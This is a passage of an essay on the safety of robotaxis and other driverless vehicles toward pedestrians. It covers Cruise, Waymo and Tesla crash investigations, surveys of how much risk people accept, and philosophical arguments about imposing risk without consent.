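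Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and told NHTSA that the new version would have kept the car still after the October impact. The agency had opened a wider investigation into whether the cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It closed that investigation in January 2025 because Cruise had recalled the software and gone out of business. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, but reaches no conclusion about whether the cars were careful enough.

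### Waymo cars near schools

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) noted that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars were nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for those surroundings.

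Waymo said the car had been travelling at 17 mph (Hawkins, *Waymo robotaxi hits child school santa monica nhtsa*, 2026). It hit the child at less than 6 mph, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026). Braking had therefore removed at least 87% of the car's kinetic energy, which probably explains why the injuries were minor.

How well the car braked doesn't settle whether it should have been going slower to begin with. At 15 mph, with the same delay and firm braking, it would have stopped just short of the child. A driver who sees double-parked cars outside a school may slow down before any child appears, but tests of emergency braking don't measure this kind of caution. The American braking standard includes a child scenario with a similar layout, in which the tester sets the car's speed in advance.

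The other Waymo investigation began without an injury. Drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing where the bus hides them. In Austin, Texas, the school district recorded Waymo cars breaking this rule 19 times. In one case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

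Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall in December, covering more than 3,000 cars. Early in 2026, School Transportation News reported that cars were still passing buses in Austin after several attempted fixes. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update.

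That doesn't prove the update made no difference. If the agency had counted incidents for three months before the update and twelve months after it, a fix that halved the rate would still leave two-thirds of the incidents in the later period. Growth in the fleet would raise that share. But Waymo had presented the update as a remedy, and its cars kept passing school buses. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The article also stresses that a query is not a finding. A citation requires someone to report the incident and an officer to act on it, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence than video from the buses.

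Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its robotaxis*. A regulator waiting for the crash rate to rise would have had no reason to act.

Road workers faced a similar hazard. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

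### The Tesla crash in Vallejo

At about 2:35 am on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man who was reportedly trying to cross Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. The driver told police that the car was in "Full Self-Driving" mode (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, so the crash isn't evidence for or against robotaxis.

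The car's video showed it braking and steering left before it hit the man at 70 mph. The public account doesn't establish whether the software or the driver braked, or when either first detected him. From 70 mph, a car needs about 86 metres to stop with a half-second delay, and about 117 metres if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. Low-beam headlights often reveal a person in dark clothing only at much shorter distances, so an attentive driver without the software might have hit him too. Investigators would need Tesla's logs to decide this. At least one other vehicle also hit him and drove away.

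Barmann describes a similar earlier case, in which a Tesla in the same mode killed a 71-year-old woman on an Arizona freeway in 2023. The company settled with her family in 2026. A private settlement can compensate a family without publicly establishing what went wrong.

### Delivery robots on pavements

In 2019 Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, wrote in CityLab that a Starship delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed while she was crossing a road in Pittsburgh. The lights changed while she was still in the road. Nothing hit her, but the robot had left her exposed to traffic, which was far more dangerous than the robot. The University of Pittsburgh paused its trial of the robots.

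404 Media reported in 2024 that a Starship robot had knocked down and injured an employee at Arizona State University. In West Hollywood in 2025, Mark Chaney, who uses a mobility scooter, posted a video of a Serve Robotics robot moving across his path and stopping, so that his scooter ran into it. A simple crash form would record this as a scooter hitting a stationary robot.

A 35-kilogram robot at walking pace has less than a three-thousandth of the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 25 mph. But a fall can break an older person's hip, and a wheelchair user often can't get around an obstacle. These cases came to light because the people involved or a reporter publicised them, so they don't show how common such incidents are.

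### Failures that recur

Uber's software mislabelled Herzberg, but better labelling would not have been enough. Cruise's car correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian for most of its approach and still failed to anticipate the danger. In both crashes, the software accounted for only a narrow range of what people and other cars might do. Uber's did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and Cruise's did not consider that another car might hit somebody.

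According to Koopman, some Cruise employees dismissed the idea that the car could have kept track of a pedestrian in such an impact, and one called it an "insane hypothetical". Similar events have happened since. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A month earlier in Miami Beach, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stopped Waymo, according to the company's report, reproduced by The Machine Record. With thousands of robotaxis on the road, designers have to expect some to be next to a crash somebody else caused.

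Track tests rarely cover what happens after an impact, and the American braking standard doesn't cover it at all. A tester could place a dummy low against the front of a stopped robotaxi, or partly underneath it, and see whether the car stays still. This test would be cheap, and it would check for the defect that led to Cruise's recall.

Regulators also have to check that a fix works. Uber said that its revised software would have braked in time, Cruise said that its recalled cars would now stay still, and Waymo said that its update would stop cars from passing buses. Only Waymo's claim has been tested at length on public roads, and NHTSA is now questioning it. A company can replay the old sensor data to show that new software handles the original crash, but this is a weak test because the developers already know how the software should respond. An outside tester should also change the details,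 for instance by moving the bus to a different kind of junction or making the pedestrian crouch.

### How much a single case can prove

One crash can prove that a failure is possible, but not that it is common. Quinn Emanuel repeats Cruise's statement that the October crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At the rate Waymo uses for human drivers, about 1.7 such injuries would be expected over those miles. A single injury is compatible with an underlying average between 0.03 and 5.6, so Cruise's fleet might have been far safer than human drivers or about three times as dangerous. NHTSA's closing summary lists three injuries, possibly over a longer period, which would not settle the question either.

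Famous cases are also a biased sample. Newspapers rarely report that a robotaxi stopped for a child, and investigators seldom examine the death of a pedestrian hit by an ordinary driver as thoroughly as they examined Herzberg's. Some cases become famous because a robotaxi was present, even if it did nothing wrong. Federal data list the Miami Beach cyclist's crash as a Waymo crash with a serious injury, although Waymo says its car was stationary and the other car caused the crash.

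Cases described as "under federal investigation" also vary widely in how much evidence supports them. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists three videos as evidence and no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate the claim. A recall is stronger evidence because the company has accepted that there is a defect, but it doesn't show how many people the defect would have hurt.

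Old cases also involve old software, so Uber's 2018 prototype is a poor guide to how well a 2026 Waymo detects a woman with a bicycle. It is still a good source of questions for Waymo, such as whether its software keeps an object's history when it relabels the object. A regulator could go further and follow the example of Thatcham's reconstruction of the Tempe crash, turning each serious crash into a track test that every operator must pass, including those whose cars have never had such a crash.

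## What people say they would accept

Crash records can show how much risk a driverless car adds or removes, but not how much risk people are willing to bear. Researchers have tried to find that out by inferring it from what people already do (revealed preference) or by asking them (expressed preference). Both methods are older than driverless cars, and both work less well for bystanders than for customers.

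### Inferring acceptance from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much benefit society demands in return for accidental deaths. He assumed that society had already reached acceptable balances by trial, error and correction. If so, the death rates people live with show what they accept. Starr used national accident records to estimate the deaths per hour of exposure for each activity, then plotted them against his estimate of its yearly benefit per person in dollars. He drew separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities.

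The curves were roughly a factor of 1,000 apart. On Starr's figures, if people accept one death per million hours from a sport they choose, they accept only one per billion hours from something imposed on them that brings the same benefit. Starr also concluded that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes about eight times the risk acceptable. People also seem, Starr concluded, to judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

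Starr's data don't support the factor of 1,000. If they did, pedestrians would be entitled to expect far more safety from robotaxis than riders are. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's points. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8 power of the benefit instead of its cube. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had placed the last point arbitrarily, because natural hazards have no benefit. Without that point, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit.

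Two curves with such different slopes cross, and the gap between them depends on where one measures it:

voluntary risk / involuntary risk ∝ B^1.8 / B^6 = B^(−4.2)

where B is the benefit. If the gap is 1,000 at one level of benefit, it is about 54 at twice that level and 3 at four times. A single point can also move a long way. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while Otway and Cohen show that another reasonable method gives about $100. They don't deny that choice and control affect what people accept. They conclude that any particular number based on these data is speculative.

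A more basic problem for bystanders is that behaviour reveals a preference only if people had an alternative. Someone who keeps skiing after reading the accident figures shows something about their attitude to the risk, but someone who crosses a busy road to reach a bus stop shows only that they needed the bus. Starr partly recognised this difficulty, warning that public acceptance of involuntary risks can come from "the influence of authorities or dogma".

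### Asking people directly

Doubts about Starr's assumptions led the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues to survey 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, in 1978. The members rated the present risk, the benefit, and the acceptable level of risk for each of 30 activities and technologies.

The members thought most of the present risks were too high, which contradicts the assumption that society has already found the right balance. Their answers fit Starr's view better on another point, because they called higher risks acceptable for activities with larger benefits. However, the risks they thought they currently faced had little connection with benefit.

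Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein review this study and its successors in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, and report that familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe affect what people accept, as well as voluntariness. These qualities tend to occur together. People who rate a hazard as voluntary usually also rate it as controllable and well known, so a survey that compares skiing with nuclear power can't show which quality matters most. Robotaxis might help separate their effects, because pedestrians are used to traffic but have no control over the software and didn't ask for it.

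The same review offers a reason one crash can change public opinion more than its casualties alone would. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths but did enormous damage to the nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people treat such an accident as information about trouble to come. Cruise's crash in San Francisco fits this account quite well. It injured one person but also exposed faults in the car's software and in the company's reports to regulators.

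The 1978 survey was small, and its respondents all belonged to one organisation, though later studies with other groups found similar patterns. A more lasting objection is that the League's members could ask for more safety without being told what they would have to pay or give up for it. Other critics thought the survey asked the wrong questions. Harry Otway, who had earlier criticised Starr's figures in detail, argued with a co-author in 1982 that disputes about risk are really about whether the people making decisions have a right to make them, and about who gets the hazards and the benefits. Slovic and colleagues reply that surveys can still inform policy without resolving every question. Otway's objection applies with some force to pedestrians, who may well think a robotaxi safe enough and still resent that a company and a state agency made the decision without them.

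### How much safer than a human driver?

Surveys on driverless cars have mostly used the second method, because there was little behaviour to observe. The best-known figure comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), a survey of 499 people in China. It concluded that driverless cars should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

Nobody in the survey was asked for that number. Interviewers showed each person a series of statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes", with frequencies of death from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. One randomly chosen group judged these as the risks of human driving and the other as the risks of self-driving cars. Each person answered "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept", and the researchers counted the last two as acceptance.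 They then fitted a line for each group,

A = a − b log f

where A is the share of people who accept the risk and f is its frequency. Reading the line backwards gives the frequency that any chosen share of people would accept. Dividing the human-driving figure by the self-driving one gives the ratio.

In an interview published as *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, Peng Liu said the results came from a single survey and were "not conclusive". A second survey has since supported them. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 549 people in South Korea the same questions about deaths and found an average ratio of 5.5, compared with 4.7 in China. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

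| Deaths per million people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual road deaths | 85 | 188 |
| Accepted by half, human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Accepted by half, self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

*Stated and actual risk of death on the road, from Liu, Wang and Vincent.*

As the table shows, the headline figure is easy to misread, because it compares two levels of safety that neither kind of car has reached. Cutting South Korea's 85 deaths per million by a factor of 4.5 would leave about 19, but half of the Korean respondents would accept no more than 2.2 from self-driving cars. To satisfy them, the cars would have to be about 38 times as safe as present traffic. In China, they would have to be 376 times as safe. People would find self-driving cars that were "four to five times as safe" about as tolerable as they find traffic now, and most of them said that traffic now is much too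 dangerous.

The ratio is probably the more reliable of the two results. People who see eight frequencies in a row may judge each one partly against the others, so a different range could have raised or lowered the levels they accepted. But both groups saw the same range, so much of that distortion should cancel out when one group's figure is divided by the other's.

Waymo's record looks good against these ratios. By the company's own benchmark, its cars are about 13 times as safe for pedestrians as human drivers. If we use IIHS's lower human crash rate, the factor falls to about three, which is above the Chinese ratio for injuries but below the Korean one. American pedestrians might answer differently from people in Tianjin or Seoul.

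The surveys also didn't specify who died, so a respondent could have pictured a passenger, a pedestrian or both. In a follow-up, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 students at a Chinese university to imagine riding in a taxi, driven either by a person or by a self-driving system with the average human driver's safety record. The students found the risk of the self-driving taxi less acceptable because they trusted it less, rather than because they feared it more. Riders can build up trust through repeated trips, but it is less clear what would earn the trust of people who only encounter the car at a crossing.

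### The same person as passenger and as pedestrian

Hulse, Xie and Galea (2018), in *Perceptions of, and behaviours around, driverless vehicles*, noted that earlier surveys had focused on buying or using the cars. In 2016 they asked 916 people in the UK to rate the risk to their own life or health, both as users of the cars and as bystanders, on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

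| | Driverless car | Human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| As a passenger | 3.18 | 2.90 |
| As a pedestrian nearby | 3.20 | 3.52 |

*Average perceived risk on a scale of 1 to 7, from Hulse and colleagues.*

As passengers, people thought the driverless car was riskier than a human driver, but as pedestrians they thought it was safer. Their rating of the driverless car hardly changed between the two roles, but they trusted human drivers more as passengers than as pedestrians. A survey that asked only about riding would have made the public look more hostile to driverless cars than it was.

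The differences are only about a third of a point, and almost none of the respondents had encountered a driverless car. Women rated the risk to them as pedestrians at 3.61 and men at 2.77, a much larger gap than the one between the two kinds of car. A low risk rating also doesn't necessarily mean acceptance. Asked about driverless cars on public roads in general, 46% were uncertain, 43% were positive or positive on certain conditions, and 10% were negative. The respondents were volunteers recruited online, 85% of them drivers, and they answered before Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg.

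Hulse and colleagues ran another survey in 2018, during a trial of small driverless pods on a riverside path in London. This time 84% were positive, but the respondents were different people and 57 of the 65 had ridden in a pod, so the result doesn't show that people come to accept these vehicles after encountering them. Only seven answered as pedestrians and one as a cyclist. The pedestrians rated the risk at 2.71 on average and the passengers at 1.65. The pods also had a top speed of about 10 mph and carried a safety steward, so even the pedestrians' answers are weak evidence of how pedestrians would rate the risk from a two-tonne driverless car on a city street.

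Pittsburgh provides a better test of familiarity, because companies were trying out full-sized cars there in ordinary traffic. BikePGH, a local group that campaigns for cyclists and pedestrians, surveyed people in 2017 and again in 2019, after Herzberg's death. *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles* (Penmetsa, Adanu and colleagues, 2019) analysed the 2017 answers and found that people who had met a self-driving car while walking or cycling expected larger safety benefits than people who hadn't. Good encounters may have reassured them, but people who already liked the technology may also have been more likely to notice the cars or remember meeting one. The cars had employees at the wheel, so respondents were judging the software and the human together.

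People's answers also change when protecting pedestrians would put their own lives at risk. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans about whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. In one, 76% said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet people preferred to buy a car that would protect its passengers, and they disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers.

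Real cars almost never face a choice like that, but they constantly face milder ones, such as whether to make the ride less comfortable by braking hard for something that might be a person. If buyers prefer the more comfortable car, manufacturers have a reason to supply it, even when those same buyers would tell a pollster that pedestrians should come first. NHTSA had a similar worry about leaving pedestrian braking to consumer ratings. The finding is some reason to give more weight to what people say as citizens than to what they buy, at least where the harm falls on someone else.

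### The conditions people set

Rating scales give people little room to explain what would make an automated car acceptable. For *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?* (2021), Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst held focus groups and online discussions around Bristol, England. Developers and regulators tended to discuss rare emergencies and exceptions to the rules, while members of the public wanted to know how the cars would handle everyday encounters, such as overtaking a cyclist or working out who goes first when a pedestrian is waiting to cross a side road without signals. They also asked who would govern the technology and whether it would make their city better to live in.

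A regulator can act on answers like these more easily than on a ratio. For example, it could require cars to leave a minimum distance when overtaking cyclists, and check the cars' logs to see whether the company complies. Ricci and colleagues add that near misses can put people off cycling. Injury figures miss people who give up cycling out of fear, and a survey is one of the few ways to find them.

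Disabled pedestrians may well set different conditions, but a general survey includes too few of them to find out. If 1% of respondents use a wheelchair (the same round figure as before), a sample of 1,000 contains ten of them, and a percentage based on ten people has a margin of error of about 31 points either way. Reducing that to five points takes about 400 wheelchair users. The researchers who watched people around the London pods saw only one person with a mobility aid. To learn what disabled residents would accept, a city would have to recruit them deliberately and ask about particular situations, such as a car that stops across a dropped kerb.

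Even a very good survey can't settle the moral question of whether it is right to impose the risk. Suppose 90% of a city's residents say they accept robotaxis. The other 10% will still have to cross streets where the cars drive, and the majority may include many people who ride in them and seldom walk. The 90% can accept the risk for themselves, but it is not obvious that they can accept it for anyone else. Widespread refusal doesn't settle the question either. Half of the Koreans surveyed would accept at most an eighth of the deaths that human drivers already cause, and few people would conclude from this that South Korea must ban cars.

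## Arguments about imposing risk without consent

Philosophers have long debated when people may impose a risk on someone who hasn't agreed to it, mostly using examples from ordinary driving, aircraft and factories.

Two simple rules for imposing risk both fail: requiring the consent of everyone exposed, and accepting any risk whose total benefit outweighs its total harm. Under the first rule, as Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, every resident of a town could veto everyone else's driving and coal fires, and almost all activity would stop. Hansson tests the second rule with an imagined gas leak in a chemical factory. If the managers send in the only qualified repairman, he has a 90% chance of dying. If they release the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending him in gives the lower expected number of deaths, 0.9 rather than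 10, but Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to do it because it would be unfair to the repairman and infringe his rights.

To compare the other answers, imagine Rosa, who walks everywhere and never rides in a robotaxi, in two cities of a million people. In each city, human drivers injure 500 pedestrians a year. After robotaxis replace many of those drivers, the number of pedestrians injured each year falls to 400. In the first city, everyone's risk falls by a fifth. In the second, most people's risk falls, but empty robotaxis circle the streets where Rosa and 9,999 others live, raising their risk by a fifth.

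| | Before robotaxis | Even city | Uneven city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians injured in a year | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Rosa's chance of injury in a year | 5 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 |

*Invented figures for comparing the arguments.*

Anyone who looks only at the total will judge the two cities equally good.

### Does a risk wrong someone it never harms?

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, argues that we have a claim against other people that they not harm us, even through no fault of their own. In her example, a man comes home and flips the light switch in his hallway. Through coincidences that nobody could have predicted, this causes a flash of electricity next door that badly burns his neighbour. Thomson thinks he has infringed the neighbour's claim, although he is not to blame. She reasons that flipping the switch would clearly have infringed the claim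 if he had known what would happen, and she doesn't see how the neighbour could have a claim only against burns that are someone's fault.

If Thomson is right, a robotaxi company can't fully answer an injured pedestrian by showing that its software met every standard. Blaming another driver isn't a complete answer either, because she holds that several people can each cause the same harm. In the Cruise crash, for example, both the Nissan's driver and the robotaxi could have caused the woman's injuries.

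Infringing a claim is sometimes permissible. Thomson would let the man flip the switch if this saved five lives and burned his neighbour only slightly, but not if it disabled the neighbour permanently. Taken strictly, that makes the even city hard to defend too, since its robotaxis will seriously injure some people whom a human driver would have missed. Thomson's thesis is about harm, so the fact that each of those people faced less risk with the robotaxis than without them does not directly address it.

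Her thesis also does not apply to Ben Fisher's daughter, whom the Waymo car never touched. If she has a complaint, it is that the car put her in danger. The philosopher Martin Smith writes in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers also accept a right against being put in danger, but run into puzzles when they try to say what the right involves.

One puzzle is how large a risk has to be before it violates the right. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, considers a rule under which an action violates someone's rights if

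probability of harm × size of harm ≥ a fixed value

He can't find a principled way to choose the value. In the natural-rights tradition he works in, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so perhaps the value should be a penny. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, reports that the US transport department recommended valuing the prevention of one death at $9.4 million. At that valuation, a penny is equivalent to a 1 in 940 million chance of death.

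This limit gives odd results when applied to traffic. The human benchmark is one pedestrian injury per 2.9 million miles. If a driver passes 20 pedestrians a mile and one injury in 50 is fatal, each pass gives a pedestrian about a 1 in 2.9 billion chance of death. A driver who passes Rosa four times exceeds the limit, but a thousand drivers who each pass her once do not, although together they put her in far more danger. Nozick also noticed that many acts, each too small to worry about, can add up to a serious risk for which no single person is responsible.

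Smith proposes changing the idea of risk instead of rights, by separating how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. Judged by normality, deploying a car that reliably fails to brake for reflective strips might wrong a road worker even if the car rarely encounters one. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, starts from the ordinary view that some risks require the consent of the person exposed to them and others don't. He adds that, at least in some cases, whoever imposes a risk must pay compensation if it leads to harm.

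### Paying for the risk

Nozick considers whether a society should ban a risky action, allow it if those responsible compensate anyone it harms, or allow it if they compensate everyone it puts at risk. He would let people act without consent only when getting it beforehand is impossible or very expensive. Robotaxis meet that condition, because a company can't find out in advance whom its cars will hit.

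But the condition isn't sufficient. Nozick would ban assault even if attackers compensated their victims in full, because everyone would live in fear and nobody would compensate the people who were afraid but never attacked. Allowing a risk in exchange for compensation is easier to justify when the risk is too small to frighten anyone.

In the uneven city, the company could pay everyone whose risk has gone up. If an injury costs $500,000, an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of one is worth $50 a year. Paying this to all 10,000 people on the affected streets would cost $500,000, the same as compensating the one extra person the cars are expected to injure. Nozick calls payment for each risk fairer but expects it to be enormously cumbersome. Paying only the injured is much simpler, and it also makes sense in the even city, where Rosa's risk has fallen but a robotaxi may still hit her. Since Nozick's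 reasoning also covers accidents, the payment wouldn't depend on proving that the company was at fault.

Arithmetic alone does not settle the amount. Nozick distinguishes full compensation, which is just enough to leave someone glad that the thing happened, from market compensation, which is what they would have negotiated beforehand. Rosa might have asked for much more than $50. If the company pays only full compensation, it keeps gains that she never had the chance to bargain for.

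Death is harder still to compensate, because the victim can't be paid. Nozick suggests that people could sell the right to their own death payment while they are alive, so that everyone at risk gets a little money in advance. That doesn't help young children much. He observes that a child who dies from risks others impose gets no benefit comparable to what those others get.

Nozick also asks who should pay when a society bans something. If it forbids a person with epilepsy to drive, he thinks the people it makes safer owe that person compensation, because driving is a normal part of almost everyone's life. He thinks they owe nothing to a factory owner whom they forbid to use an unusually dangerous process. Robotaxis fit both descriptions, because they are a new industrial process but may also be the best substitute for driving for someone who can't drive. Nozick admits that his principle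 depends heavily on how one classifies an action.

### What each person could reasonably reject

The contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon allows an action only under principles that nobody could reasonably reject on their own behalf, so it doesn't add up benefits across people. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people a slight discomfort. Bob has a far stronger reason to object than any one of them does, so contractualism forbids killing him, however many people it would spare.

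Contractualists disagree about when to compare people's objections. Some judge a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome (the ex ante view), and others by how people fare once somebody has been harmed (the ex post view). *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes a case that Johann Frick uses to defend the ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one leg of each. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Under the ex post view, the first vaccine is better, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg.

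Frick picks the second vaccine because anyone who cared only about one particular child would choose it. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. Whatever happens, the doctors can tell every family that they did what was best for their child, given what they knew.

A robotaxi company could say the same to Rosa in the even city. Her prospects have improved even though she never rides, so on this view she can't reasonably reject the robotaxis. But the ex ante view may also justify the uneven city, because it discounts her possible injury by its low probability, and a rider's certain loss of a useful service may then outweigh the discounted injury.

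Rosa has a better objection to the uneven city, based on a principle from Yunmeng Cai that Endörfer discusses. Under this principle, people can reject a risk if a lower one would bring a similar benefit. If the company could park its empty cars elsewhere at little cost, Rosa could reject how it runs the service without rejecting the service. The same argument applies in the even city if the company leaves out a cheap precaution.

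Rüger mainly objects that Frick's view gives too much weight to ignorance about who will be harmed. In Rüger's example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at the one box of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 boxes of heavy glass, which stop the bullets but leave the people inside disfigured, at 9.5 on the same scale. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist would say you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are slightly better if the villain shoots at the ordinary box (about 9.62 against 9.52), so on Frick's view you should let the person in it die. Rüger sees no reason why making the glass opaque should change whom you save.

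The same thing can happen in traffic. If the company in the uneven city redistributed its empty cars at random across the whole city every night, nobody could be identified in advance as worse off, and the ex ante complaint would disappear even if the cars injured just as many people. I give Frick's view more credit here than Rüger does, because spreading a danger is fairer than leaving it on Rosa's street, although spreading it doesn't help the people who are hit.

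Endörfer presses that point with the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing aircraft. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one in a million chance of such an injury. Airlines could pay $500,000 to each person injured, or pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. The expected value is the same, so the ex ante view gives no reason to prefer the first scheme, and it would favour the second if the advance payment rose to a dollar. Endörfer finds it callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his dollar. People who dislike risk would want more than a dollar, but Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger advance payment would satisfy them too, and Jeb would still have lost an arm and lack the money to cope.

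Endörfer therefore prefers the ex post view. Critics consider it far too strict because almost every useful activity eventually injures somebody. He replies that such activities can be permissible under this view if the injured receive enough compensation. Where compensation is impossible, as with death, an activity can still be permissible if it prevents more deaths than it causes, which is partly why society lets ambulances break traffic rules.

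Under this reply, robotaxis are permissible in both of Rosa's cities. Somebody suffers a serious injury with or without robotaxis, so the strongest complaints on each side are equal, and the fall from 500 injuries to 400 breaks the tie. Rosa's complaint that her own street has become more dangerous does not affect the result. This supports a suspicion that Barbara Fried raises about contractualist principles in general in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015). She argues that many of them add up harms under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct. The tie-breaker would not favor a robotaxi service that mostly replaced walking and bus trips, because the service would prevent few injuries to offset the ones it caused.

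The ex post view also needs to say when an injury is foreseeable. Endörfer sets the threshold where each of n people faces a risk of about 1/n, and describes this as a probability near one that somebody suffers the harm. But the chance of at least one injury at that level is only

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 63%

and reaching 95% takes a risk of about 3/n each. The difference matters for small trials. A company that expects to injure one person a year has a 63% chance of injuring somebody in the first year and a 99% chance within five, so it could stay under a strict threshold by asking for permission one year at a time.

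### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people and asks what can override it, correcting one rule after another. If a rule allows any risk whose total benefit is greater, one person can suffer for another's gain. He then considers a rule that requires the benefit to the person at risk to outweigh the risk, but this would stop all car traffic, because people gain nothing from most of the strangers' journeys that endanger them.

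People can do better by trading risks. The legal philosopher Charles Fried, whom Nozick discusses, suggested that everyone would agree to a pool in which each person may impose normal risks on the others in return for accepting theirs. Drivers do something like this with each other. Rosa gets a poor deal because she has no car and can't impose a comparable risk on anyone.

Hansson therefore allows exchanges of different kinds of risk and benefit. You might live near a factory that makes something only other people use, while they live near one that makes something you use. Rosa doesn't drive, but lorries stock her local shop and an ambulance would come if she fell ill. A system can still be unjust even if it benefits everyone, for instance if one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final rule allows people to put someone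 at risk only as part of a fair system of shared risks that leaves that person better off.

The even city probably passes Hansson's rule. Rosa is safer, and she shares equally in the gain in safety, although the riders also get a service and the company gets the fares. The uneven city fails if the system includes only the robotaxis, since they make her worse off. If the system includes all of the city's transport, or its whole economy, she almost certainly benefits overall, and the question is whether her share is fair. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and says it needs to be made more specific. Without a limit on what counts as the system, a company can defend nearly any local danger by pointing to benefits elsewhere.

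His rule is still the most useful of these for a city, because it requires a justification to Rosa herself and not only to the public as a whole. The company could supply one by moving its empty cars, slowing them on her street or paying for a safer crossing there. Any of these would cost less than abandoning the service, so it is hard to argue that she should put up with the extra risk.

### Road trials as experiments

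The case for consent is stronger when a company is still finding out how dangerous its cars are. Goedicke and colleagues quote an Uber engineer who compared the company's self-driving cars to "a science experiment". They argue that road trials fit the definition of research in the Common Rule, the American regulation that protects people in federally funded studies, because the trials are systematic investigations meant to produce general knowledge. The rule doesn't bind most of these companies because they pay for their own trials, but its ethical basis is widely accepted.

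The Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics, sets out three principles. Respect for persons normally requires informed consent. Beneficence requires researchers to keep risks low and to run only studies whose benefits outweigh the risks. Justice requires a fair distribution of burdens and benefits. Road trials of self-driving cars do poorly on justice, because people near the cars bear the risk while the company gains most of the knowledge.

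Medical research can sometimes go ahead when consent is impossible. A federal waiver, for example, lets ambulance crews test new treatments on unconscious patients. An ethics board must approve each study, and the researchers must consult the community beforehand and publish the results afterwards. Goedicke and colleagues think that approval by public authorities can serve a similar purpose for road trials, provided the authorities are well informed. Officials can't consent on anyone's behalf if they lack important safety information. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA, for instance, left out that its car had dragged a woman along the road.

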